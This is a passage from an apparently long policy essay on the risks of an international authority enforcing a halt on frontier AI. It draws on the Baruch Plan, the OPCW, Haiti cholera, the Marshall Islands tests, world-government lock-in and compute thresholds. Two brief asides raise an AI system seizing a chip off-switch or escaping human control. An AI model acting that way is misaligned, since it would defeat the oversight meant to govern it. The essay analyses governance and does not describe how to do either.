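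Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for making the halt hard to end. Lifting it too late would deprive people of years of better medicine and other benefits, but if governments lift it too early and alignment fails, there may be no second chance. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades, even if leaders later choose a shorter one.

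The halt could also end before anyone solves alignment. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. The evidence for such a project would come mostly from intelligence agencies, and the officials who presented it might already want to resume development.

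## Who controls an international body and who can hold it to account

The staff of an international authority answer to the governments that created it, some of which are much stronger than others. A strong member may use its money and allies to steer the authority for its own purposes. The authority may also harm people in a country with little influence, who then find that no court will hear their case. There is no direct evidence of how either danger would affect an AI authority, but both have occurred in nuclear and chemical weapons control and in UN peacekeeping.

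### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of nuclear energy. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the full text.

An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would control the supply of uranium and thorium, and only it could research atomic explosives. Inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would not have to prove what the plant was for. The MIRI draft's assumption about the purpose of large training runs works in much the same way.

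Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to use the veto to escape a penalty. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which would leave little time for debate. The punishable offences included "willful interference" with the authority's work, which could cover a government merely keeping inspectors waiting.

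The plan would have taken effect in stages, in an order that favoured the United States. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until much later. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned the Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan without losing much. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same criticism at the time, comparing the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to play.

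The Soviet government also feared the authority itself. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose important votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that the controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to give up its bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building one.

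On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would almost certainly have failed even without Soviet fear of American control, because Stalin was set on having a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. By the middle of 1946 the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda. Some of Baruch's critics pointed out that the veto mattered less than he thought, since other countries could go to war with a violator without the Security Council's permission. Still, the Soviet worry about majority voting was reasonable, because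 the country with the most allies would have benefited most from it, even though the same rule applied to everyone.

Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote their study partly to draw lessons for AI, conclude that any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may look like a mortal threat to the other. They also think a bargain would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equally strong. That is encouraging for the MIRI draft, since China has its own leading AI companies, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. Both founders would also have to declare their chips by the same deadline, and each would keep a veto. But the comparison is limited because private companies build most AI and people already use it throughout the economy. Also, a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more of them, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which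 more powerful AI would stop being useful.

Some AI proposals would deliberately give one country the leading role. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to check national AI rules, and would deny advanced chips to countries that didn't meet its standards. The United States would lead an allied project to train the most capable models. Belfield argues that this project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or government. That may be true for the participating allies, but agreements with adversaries come in the project's last phase, so China would be in roughly the Soviet Union's position, judging an institution its rivals had already built.

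### The removal of José Bustani

A strong member can also control an authority by choosing who runs it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that states have destroyed their chemical weapons. Its first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation, a year before his first term ended.

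On 21 March 2002 the United States, which paid a large share of the budget, asked the organisation's executive council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell short of the required two-thirds majority. The United States then requested a special meeting of all member states, who dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

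The American government accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and damaging staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty. Membership would have brought his inspectors into the country and might have weakened the case for war. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, has denied this and blamed Bustani's management. The timing makes Bustani's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

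Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the decision was political and that the tribunal had no right to review it. In July 2003 the judges ruled in *Judgment No. 2232* that the dismissal was unlawful. They found that the member states had acted "at the insistent request of the United States", had given extremely vague reasons, and had never let Bustani defend himself before an independent body. They wrote that if governments could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, its officials would be vulnerable to political pressure.

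Bustani also claimed that the United States had threatened to stop paying its contributions unless he left. The judges did not rule on this, because the lack of a fair procedure was enough to decide the case. They awarded him his lost salary up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros for the harm to him personally. He had not asked for his job back. By the time of the judgment, a successor had held it for about a year and the invasion of Iraq had already taken place.

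The case shows how much influence a country can have without a veto. Most of the 98 governments that voted or abstained did not support the dismissal, but few were willing to oppose it. If the members had needed consensus, any of the seven opponents could have kept Bustani in office. The council in the MIRI draft works by consensus, so the United States and China could each resist the other's attempt to remove the director-general. The same rule could protect a director-general who really was incompetent or corrupt, as long as one founder found that person useful.

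### Legal immunity and cholera in Haiti

Bustani could at least sue his employer, but people outside an international organisation usually can't sue it, because treaties give most such organisations immunity from national courts. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN waives it. The convention also requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims against it.

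International bodies have immunity for a good reason. If any national court could give orders to the UN, a government that disliked a peacekeeping mission could have its own judges stop it. An AI authority without immunity would face the same problem. A company could ask a friendly court to delay an inspection for a few weeks while it finished a forbidden training run. But immunity also removes one of the main ways to hold an organisation accountable for its mistakes, as it did when Haitian cholera victims sued the UN.

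Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, nine months after a catastrophic earthquake. The country had no recorded cases for at least a century before that. UN peacekeepers had recently arrived from Nepal, where cholera was circulating, and sewage from their camp near Mirebalais got into a tributary of the Artibonite, Haiti's longest river. Many people downstream drank the water or washed in it. Geneticists later found that the Haitian strain was almost identical to samples from Nepal. Officials counted about 820,000 cases and nearly 10,000 deaths, and the real numbers were probably higher.

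In 2011 a UN-appointed panel of experts concluded that human waste had brought a South Asian strain of cholera into a river in Haiti, but it did not blame any person or group. Two years later the same experts wrote that the UN peacekeepers' camp was the most likely source.

Lawyers for about 5,000 Haitians filed claims with the UN in November 2011, asking for compensation, clean water and an apology. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to hear such claims, but nobody had set one up. In February 2013 the UN refused to consider the claims, saying they would require a review of political and policy matters.

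The victims then sued in New York. They argued that the UN had broken the 1946 convention by offering no other remedy, and had therefore lost its immunity. The US government supported the UN, and a judge dismissed the case in January 2015. In August 2016 an appeals court agreed that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it provided a remedy.

Publicity achieved more than the lawsuit. In 2016 Philip Alston, a law professor who advised the UN on extreme poverty, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". That December, six years after the cholera outbreak, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told Haitians that the UN was "profoundly sorry" for its role, but he did not accept legal responsibility. The UN announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims, but relied on voluntary donations, which had raised about 5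 percent of the money by 2020.

An AI authority could cause similar harm by accident. Suppose its inspectors wrongly ordered a data centre to power down, and a hospital that relied on it lost access to its records. If the authority had immunity as broad as the UN's, neither the hospital nor its patients could sue it. The ombudsperson who reviews some UN sanctions couldn't help them either.

People harmed by the authority might be able to sue a government instead of the authority itself. After Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, Dutch courts ruled that the UN was immune from suit for failing to protect them. But in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for about 350 of the deaths, because Dutch peacekeepers had sent the men out of their compound. National agencies would carry out most of a halt, so such lawsuits could matter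 a great deal in countries with independent courts. They would help less if foreign inspectors made the mistake and their own government also claimed immunity.

### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

In the Marshall Islands, a powerful country harmed people whom the UN was supposed to protect from it. The United States captured the islands from Japan in 1944. From July 1947 it governed them as a UN trust territory and promised to "protect the inhabitants against the loss of their lands and resources". Between 1946 and 1958 it carried out 67 nuclear tests there, all but the first two under the trusteeship.

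The largest test, code-named Bravo, took place on 1 March 1954. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected, and radioactive ash fell on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap. The Americans took two days to evacuate the people there. Many islanders suffered burns and lost their hair, and some later developed thyroid tumours.

In April a group of Marshallese petitioned the UN to stop the tests. If the tests had to continue, they asked for better precautions and fair payment to people who lost their land. That July the UN's Trusteeship Council, on which the United States sat, considered the petition and urged the United States to take precautions and compensate the islanders, but did not call for an end to the tests. The United States carried out 50 of the 67 tests after that decision. A second petition in 1956 did not stop them either.

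The petitions did put the islanders' complaints on record and get the American government to make public promises. People living near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan had no such opportunity. But the Trusteeship Council could only make recommendations. The Pacific islands were also the only trust territory the UN classed as strategic, which gave the final say to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The testing stopped in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were starting talks on a test ban amid worldwide alarm about fallout.

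Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States paid $150 million to settle all claims from the tests, and the islanders could no longer pursue them in American courts. A special tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion in damages, but the money ran out and most of the awards remain unpaid.

The founders of the MIRI council would have a similar advantage, since each could veto a finding against itself.

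### Whether a Chinese regulator could be independent

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would stop work on the most powerful models for twenty years. It calls for the national regulators enforcing the halt to have "adequate independence from political decision-making", and would let them shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

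That kind of independence is unrealistic in China, where the Communist Party stands above every government agency. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group, criticised Chinese regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest stock market launch in history. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision. The case suggests that the country's leaders decide when a regulator uses its strongest powers. It doesn't show that regulators acted only to punish Ma, because they had real worries about Ant's lending.

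Under a halt, the Chinese Communist Party could tell the regulator to ignore a secret state laboratory, or to close a company whose owner had displeased the Party. Local officials might also protect AI companies that brought jobs and investment. During a campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

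A treaty could rely on competent regulators and outside checks. China's nuclear safety regulator sits inside a ministry, works with the International Atomic Energy Agency and has a good safety record by most accounts. This approach might work well for counting chips, because foreign inspectors could repeat the count. It would do much less for a researcher arrested on a charge of breaking the research ban, because inspectors could not easily tell whether the charge was true. Stronger central control might make local officials more honest, but it would also make the regulator easier to use against the Communist Party's opponents.

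Regulators' independence isn't guaranteed in the United States either. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the country's independent regulatory agencies to submit their important rules to the White House for review. If a treaty depended on an independent American regulator, that regulator could lose its independence without any change to the treaty's text.

### The American rejection of central control

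The US government has rejected an international authority over AI. At a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated this in New Delhi in February 2026, adding that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

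The administration has since become more willing to talk to China. In September 2026 Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It is officially called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but only because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. About a week later, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

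The talks continued anyway. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

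None of this comes close to a halt. The announcements did not mention inspections or limits on training, and the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China only days before the Shenzhen meeting. But they give some idea of the kind of authority the United States might accept if it changed its mind. Its government objects most strongly to global bodies and has been most flexible in private talks with one rival. A council of two therefore seems more likely than one with fifteen seats, and it would leave most countries with even less say.

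### Whether two rivals can check each other

Defenders of a two-country council can reply that mutual suspicion is a better safeguard than an independent regulator or a court. As under the START treaty, each country could retaliate if the other's inspectors abused their access, and each would have a strong motive to expose cheating. Neither country would have to trust the international staff, because either could veto their decisions. The veto also answers the Soviet objection of 1946 fairly well, since neither country could outvote the other and turn the authority against it.

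Rivalry between states sometimes helps people with no power of their own. Soviet propaganda often publicized racial segregation in the United States. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The Court ruled against them in 1954. American officials were competing for the good opinion of people in Asia and Africa, and China and the United States might compete in the same way.

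A rival may keep quiet about an abuse that it also commits, and even if it objects, the abuse may continue. Soviet delegates attacked American nuclear tests in the Pacific while their own government was testing bombs in Kazakhstan, and neither country stopped until it suited both. The founders of an AI authority would have even more reason to keep quiet, because each would need the other's cooperation to maintain the halt. The United States might say little about an imprisoned Chinese researcher if China said little about an American raid on a laboratory in Mexico. The people harmed would need one of the two governments to decide that their case was worth a dispute.

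A few other countries would have some power over the founders. The United States and China could not easily control the world's chip supply without ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea. The Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to cooperate until they got a seat on the council or a court for their citizens. Taiwan could try, but it depends on American weapons and China claims it as its own territory. Haiti and the Marshall Islands have nothing comparable to withhold.

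## Whether a worldwide authority could become permanent

Tyrannies often end because foreign armies defeat them, exiles organise against them, or their own subjects see that life is better in neighbouring countries. A government of the whole world would have no neighbours, so critics fear that one bad generation of rulers could hold it forever. An authority that counted AI chips would have far less power than a world government, but it would reach almost every country, and its members could attack states that never joined. Scher and colleagues want it to be able to last for decades.

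### Nowhere to flee and no rival

In the first volume of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Edward Gibbon wrote that someone who angered a tyrant in eighteenth-century Europe could usually escape to another country. But Rome had ruled so much of the known world that it became "a safe and dreary prison" for an emperor's enemies.

Opponents of world government more often quote Immanuel Kant. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a league of free states to prevent war, and preferred even quarrelling states to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Anyone who cites Kant to show that a world state would be permanent therefore has to explain what has changed since 1795, and the usual answer is technology.

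The atomic bomb made world government a practical question. In November 1945 Albert Einstein proposed in the *Atlantic Monthly* that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union commit their armed forces to a world government. "Do I fear the tyranny of a world government? Of course I do," he said, but he feared another war more. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons make a world of fully independent states too dangerous, but thinks a world state holding all the weapons would be dangerous too. One person can decide to use them within minutes, and the people who would die have no say. Deudney would prefer states to restrain one another through arms control so thorough that nobody, including a central government, could use the weapons quickly.

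The economist Bryan Caplan tried to quantify the danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In a 2005 preview on Econlib, he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. Succession was a weakness because the next leader might not share the founder's zeal. A world regime would leave no free countries to tempt its subjects.

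Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, and he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he lowers the chance to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. Caplan admits that these are guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributes to political unification. By his figures, an authority that raised the chance of a single world state by ten percentage points would add about 2.5 points to the risk of lasting tyranny, while one that left the world's countries independent would add very little.

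Ilya Somin, a law professor, is more concerned that people would be unable to leave. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Somin argues that moving to another country gives people a better political choice than voting does. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy, and they would know even less about the affairs of the whole world. People choosing where to live have good reason to learn, because their own choice decides the outcome. Somin, who supports a strong presumption in favour of open borders, concedes that a world government might make it easier to move between regions, but argues that people would have nowhere else to go if it became oppressive.

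Somin also points out that a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose a democratic world government has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The chance that it does so within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. (The essay gives 37 percent, which is the chance that it survives.) The same calculation shows how the risk of abuse would grow with the length of a halt, if the yearly risk stayed constant:

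| Yearly risk of falling under a dictatorship | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent | 63 percent |
| 3 percent | 26 percent | 60 percent | 95 percent |

Nobody knows which row would apply to an AI authority. Somin guesses that under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 percent, but he considers even a much smaller risk serious enough to avoid.

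The history of totalitarian states reasonably supports the argument, though the sample is small. Other countries destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of the West helped to bring down communism in eastern Europe. North Korea fits less well, because the Kim family has held power since the 1940s and passed it on twice, despite a rich and free neighbour with the same language. The family has kept power largely by stopping people from leaving or learning about the outside world. A world government would not need these restrictions to hide a better alternative, because there would be none.

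### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) presents the best-known argument for stronger global authority. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and notes that a technology cannot be uninvented.

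As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might ban glass, raid homes and pay informers, but they would probably still lose many cities. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the penalty, that would be thousands of people worldwide.

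The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no global body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people and governments have a wide range of motives, some of them destructive. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

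Human motives are hard to change, so Bostrom concentrates on the other two features. Preventive policing would let a state stop almost anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. In the most extreme version, everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch whatever it flags. Bostrom calculates that monitoring all of humanity this way, at $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would force reluctant states to police their own people, and stop governments from using dangerous technologies against each other.

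For now, controlling AI mostly requires agreement between states. As long as training a frontier model takes something like 100,000 chips, only a few companies and governments can do it, and other countries could restrain them without watching ordinary people. If algorithms improved until a laptop was enough, AI would be more like the glass-and-metal bomb, and stopping its misuse might require surveillance of everyone. The MIRI draft's research ban is supposed to prevent such improvements.

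Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make it impossible to live unconventionally. He also accepts that a world government would have a "single point of failure", because if a harmful ideology captured it, the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system built only for emergencies would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Bostrom suggests dividing control among several independent parties and showing officials only the information they need, but leaves open whether this would work in practice.

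Other passages in the paper are less reassuring. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep its own nuclear weapons in case a country secretly built some. He also says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone else would be enough. He recommends neither arrangement and reaches no verdict on whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good overall. When the post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* described his plan as a supposed cure-all, a commenter fairly replied that Bostrom discusses these dangers and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk.

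Bostrom's strongest argument is that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a black ball might give only days of warning. A system that governments built carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, because they wouldn't need to rush out a worse one in a panic. This is plausible, but anyone who wanted the system for other reasons could make the same argument.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that this way of thinking favours dangerous remedies, because almost any concentration of power looks reasonable when the alternative is the end of humanity. In their view, governments could justify extraordinary measures with reasoning supplied by a small group of scholars with unusual moral views. They want a wider range of people to judge such risks, and they object to treating technological progress as unstoppable.

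Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies more strongly to Bostrom's surveillance system than to a halt on AI. Bostrom's urn metaphor treats inventions as random draws, but companies building superintelligence know roughly what they are trying to make. A halt would keep superintelligence from being invented, which should require less power over the public than letting everyone have the technology and then watching how they use it. But their point about who decides is hard to answer, because under the MIRI draft two governments would judge both how great the danger was and how much power they needed to deal with it.

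A system that concentrates on one danger may also miss others. According to Bayesian Investor's review *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan's chapter says that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle the ones they take seriously. An authority whose staff had spent thirty years guarding against superintelligence might be slow to notice that its own chip controls were causing a different harm.

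### From a chip authority to a world state

Somin fears that a powerful enough global institution would in effect become a world state, and that voters might not notice. He cites federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia, where the central government has tended to gain power, especially in crises.

The European Union is a better test, because it began with control of a single strategic industry. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, which he said would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries set up the authority in 1952. It could tax coal and steel producers and fine companies that broke its rules. Over the next half-century, the institutions that grew out of it gained a parliament, a powerful court and a currency.

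But Schuman had openly called the plan a first step towards a European federation, and each major transfer of power needed a treaty that every member ratified. The Union still has no army, and Britain left in 2020. The coal and steel treaty also had a fifty-year term and expired on schedule in 2002.

Most technical agencies have grown much less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has no police or soldiers. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, governments agreed in 1997 on broader inspection rights, but each country could choose whether to accept them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls, much as the MIRI draft restricts trade in chips. Somin praises the protocol as proof that countries can solve global problems without a world government, and says agreements between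 a few major powers would often be enough. The MIRI draft begins as such an agreement, but with far more intrusive powers.

To become a permanent tyranny, an AI authority would need control over armed force, succession, information and exit. The draft would give it only part of what it needs:

| Condition for lock-in | What the authority would hold | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | A legal basis for members to attack forbidden AI projects | Its own soldiers, and command of national armies |
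| Succession | Founders who can veto changes to their own position | Control over who governs the United States or China |
| Information | Chip registers, research records and power over AI publications | Control of news, schools and general political debate |
| Exit | Pressure on non-members through chip supplies and the threat of attack | Power to stop people from emigrating |

The biggest gap in the authority's power is its lack of an army. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the authority's staff could not make any of them obey. The United States and China might dominate everyone else if they acted together for decades, but they would have to agree on much more than chips. The Soviet Union and the Western allies defeated Germany together in 1945 and were preparing for war with each other within a few years. However, if one founder collapsed or surrendered to the other, the survivor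 would inherit a worldwide inspection system with no rival to restrain it.

A leader's death would offer less protection against a worldwide authority than it did against Stalin or Mao, because the institution would outlive whoever led it. American elections would regularly replace the leaders of one founding country, but the authority's staff might stay for decades. The authority would naturally hire people who believed that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and promote the cautious ones. After thirty years, they could block any relaxation of the halt without anyone having planned it.

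The authority would control only a narrow range of information, but it could withhold important evidence about whether the halt was still needed. Dissidents could still flee from one member state to a freer one, but AI researchers could not move anywhere that allowed large training runs. It therefore seems much more plausible that a chip authority would prolong its own existence than that it would govern the world.

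### An authority with the only frontier system

Control of advanced AI could give a worldwide authority much of what it would otherwise lack to become permanent. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world exempt from a moratorium on developing advanced AI. Scher and colleagues also suggest that a single, internationally monitored project might build superintelligence once the halt had achieved its aims.

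Whoever controlled that project might no longer need many people's cooperation. Autonomous weapons might carry out orders that soldiers would refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet troops refused coup leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems could also read everything a country's citizens write, as the software in Bostrom's surveillance system would, while today no government can afford enough officials to do that. And AI could preserve the institution's goals after its founder died. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution run by sufficiently advanced AI could preserve its goals for an extremely long time, because the systems could keep exact copies of those goals and check later versions against them.

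This would require AI that reliably did what its controllers wanted, which nobody yet knows how to build at that level. If the AI escaped human control, the result might still be permanent, but it would harm the authority too.

The MIRI authority would not have a system like this during the halt. Its technical body could copy only models far weaker than the best existing ones, which would stay with their owners. The American and Chinese governments could probably get access to those models, so they would have an advantage over other countries, but not over each other.

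The risk that the authority becomes permanent would grow sharply when the halt ended. By then, governments would have spent years getting used to a system in which nobody could build a competing model without permission. If the same authority then started the only project allowed to build superintelligence, it would have the most powerful technology in the world and the power to stop anyone from catching up. A chip authority that could only refuse permission would be much less dangerous than one that also ran this project. But if several countries each built superintelligence instead, they might return to the race that the halt was supposed to stop.

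### A halt that nobody restarts

Some opponents worry less about tyranny than about a halt that never ends. The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI progress depends on investment and on Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. Because investment depends on momentum and investors are easily frightened, a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

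Katja Grace had taken the opposite view three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers' views on extinction, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She thinks those who worry about this also assume that people today will act much more sensibly than people in the future, so that today's generation must decide for all the others. She finds this so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something.

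Past pauses mostly support Grace's view. In 1974 leading biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the work resumed under safety rules within about two years. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. Funding for AI fell during the "AI winters" of the 1970s and around 1990, and investors came back both times.

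A government can recover lost skills if it wants them badly enough. By the 2000s, the United States had forgotten how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Engineers worked out how to make it again, though it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

Moore's law would also help a restart more than wolajacy suggests. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after thirty years. The MIRI council could weaken this effect by capping chip production.

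Nuclear power is the best evidence that a halt could last. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although the technology worked and the country kept needing electricity. Cost was a large part of the reason, along with fear. During those years, France and South Korea built dozens of reactors and China began a large programme, so Americans could see what they were missing and buy foreign expertise. Under a worldwide halt, no country could show the others what better AI would do for its hospitals or its economy. Somin's point about competition between governments therefore applies to a well-meaning halt as well as to a tyranny.

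Grace's answer also depends on future people being able to act on what they want. Either founder could keep the formal halt in place against the wishes of the rest of the world. But the other could still withdraw or start a secret project, so a permanent halt would require both governments to keep choosing it for generations. That seems unlikely. A halt of forty or fifty years is much easier to imagine. It would be short in the history of humanity, but many people alive today would die before it ended.

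## Rules and technical designs that limit abuse

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen people from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, made the early case for governing AI through its hardware. In 2024 they also warned that controls on compute could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They feared that companies would try to capture the regulators and that thieves would target the regulators' files. If chips had an off switch, hackers or an AI system that nobody controlled might seize it.

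"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes five guardrails. Regulators should exempt small-scale computing, use technology that protects privacy, and restrict hardware in advance only where the harm would be too great for anyone to pay for afterwards. They should review their thresholds at least once a year. The law should limit what regulators can demand and from whom, and provide for court review, internal watchdogs, whistleblower protection and public reports.

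Sastry and colleagues left most details open, and the legal procedures they described were mainly for national regulators. Treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons better show how such safeguards work between states. Engineers have since designed several technical safeguards but built few of them.

### Narrow scope and fixed limits

Officials have fewer ways to abuse their authority if a treaty gives them a short list of powers and sets a numerical limit that only the member states can change. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground, and they never changed that limit. But they argued about how to measure the size of the tests. The US government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high.

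A fixed limit works better for bombs than for AI, because the same number of chips can do more each year. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. Satellites may miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it could name the owners of 15.7 million. Governments could do better with tax records and compulsory declarations.

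A limit of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to enforce today and would affect almost no one. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, in about six years 16 chips could do the work that 10,000 do now. A treaty could set a schedule of falling limits in advance, which would stop officials from timing a cut to hurt a particular company, but the schedule would be wrong whenever progress came in jumps.

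A halt would also have to start early to keep monitoring narrow. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), once someone has trained a model that is catastrophically dangerous to run, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

### Managed access

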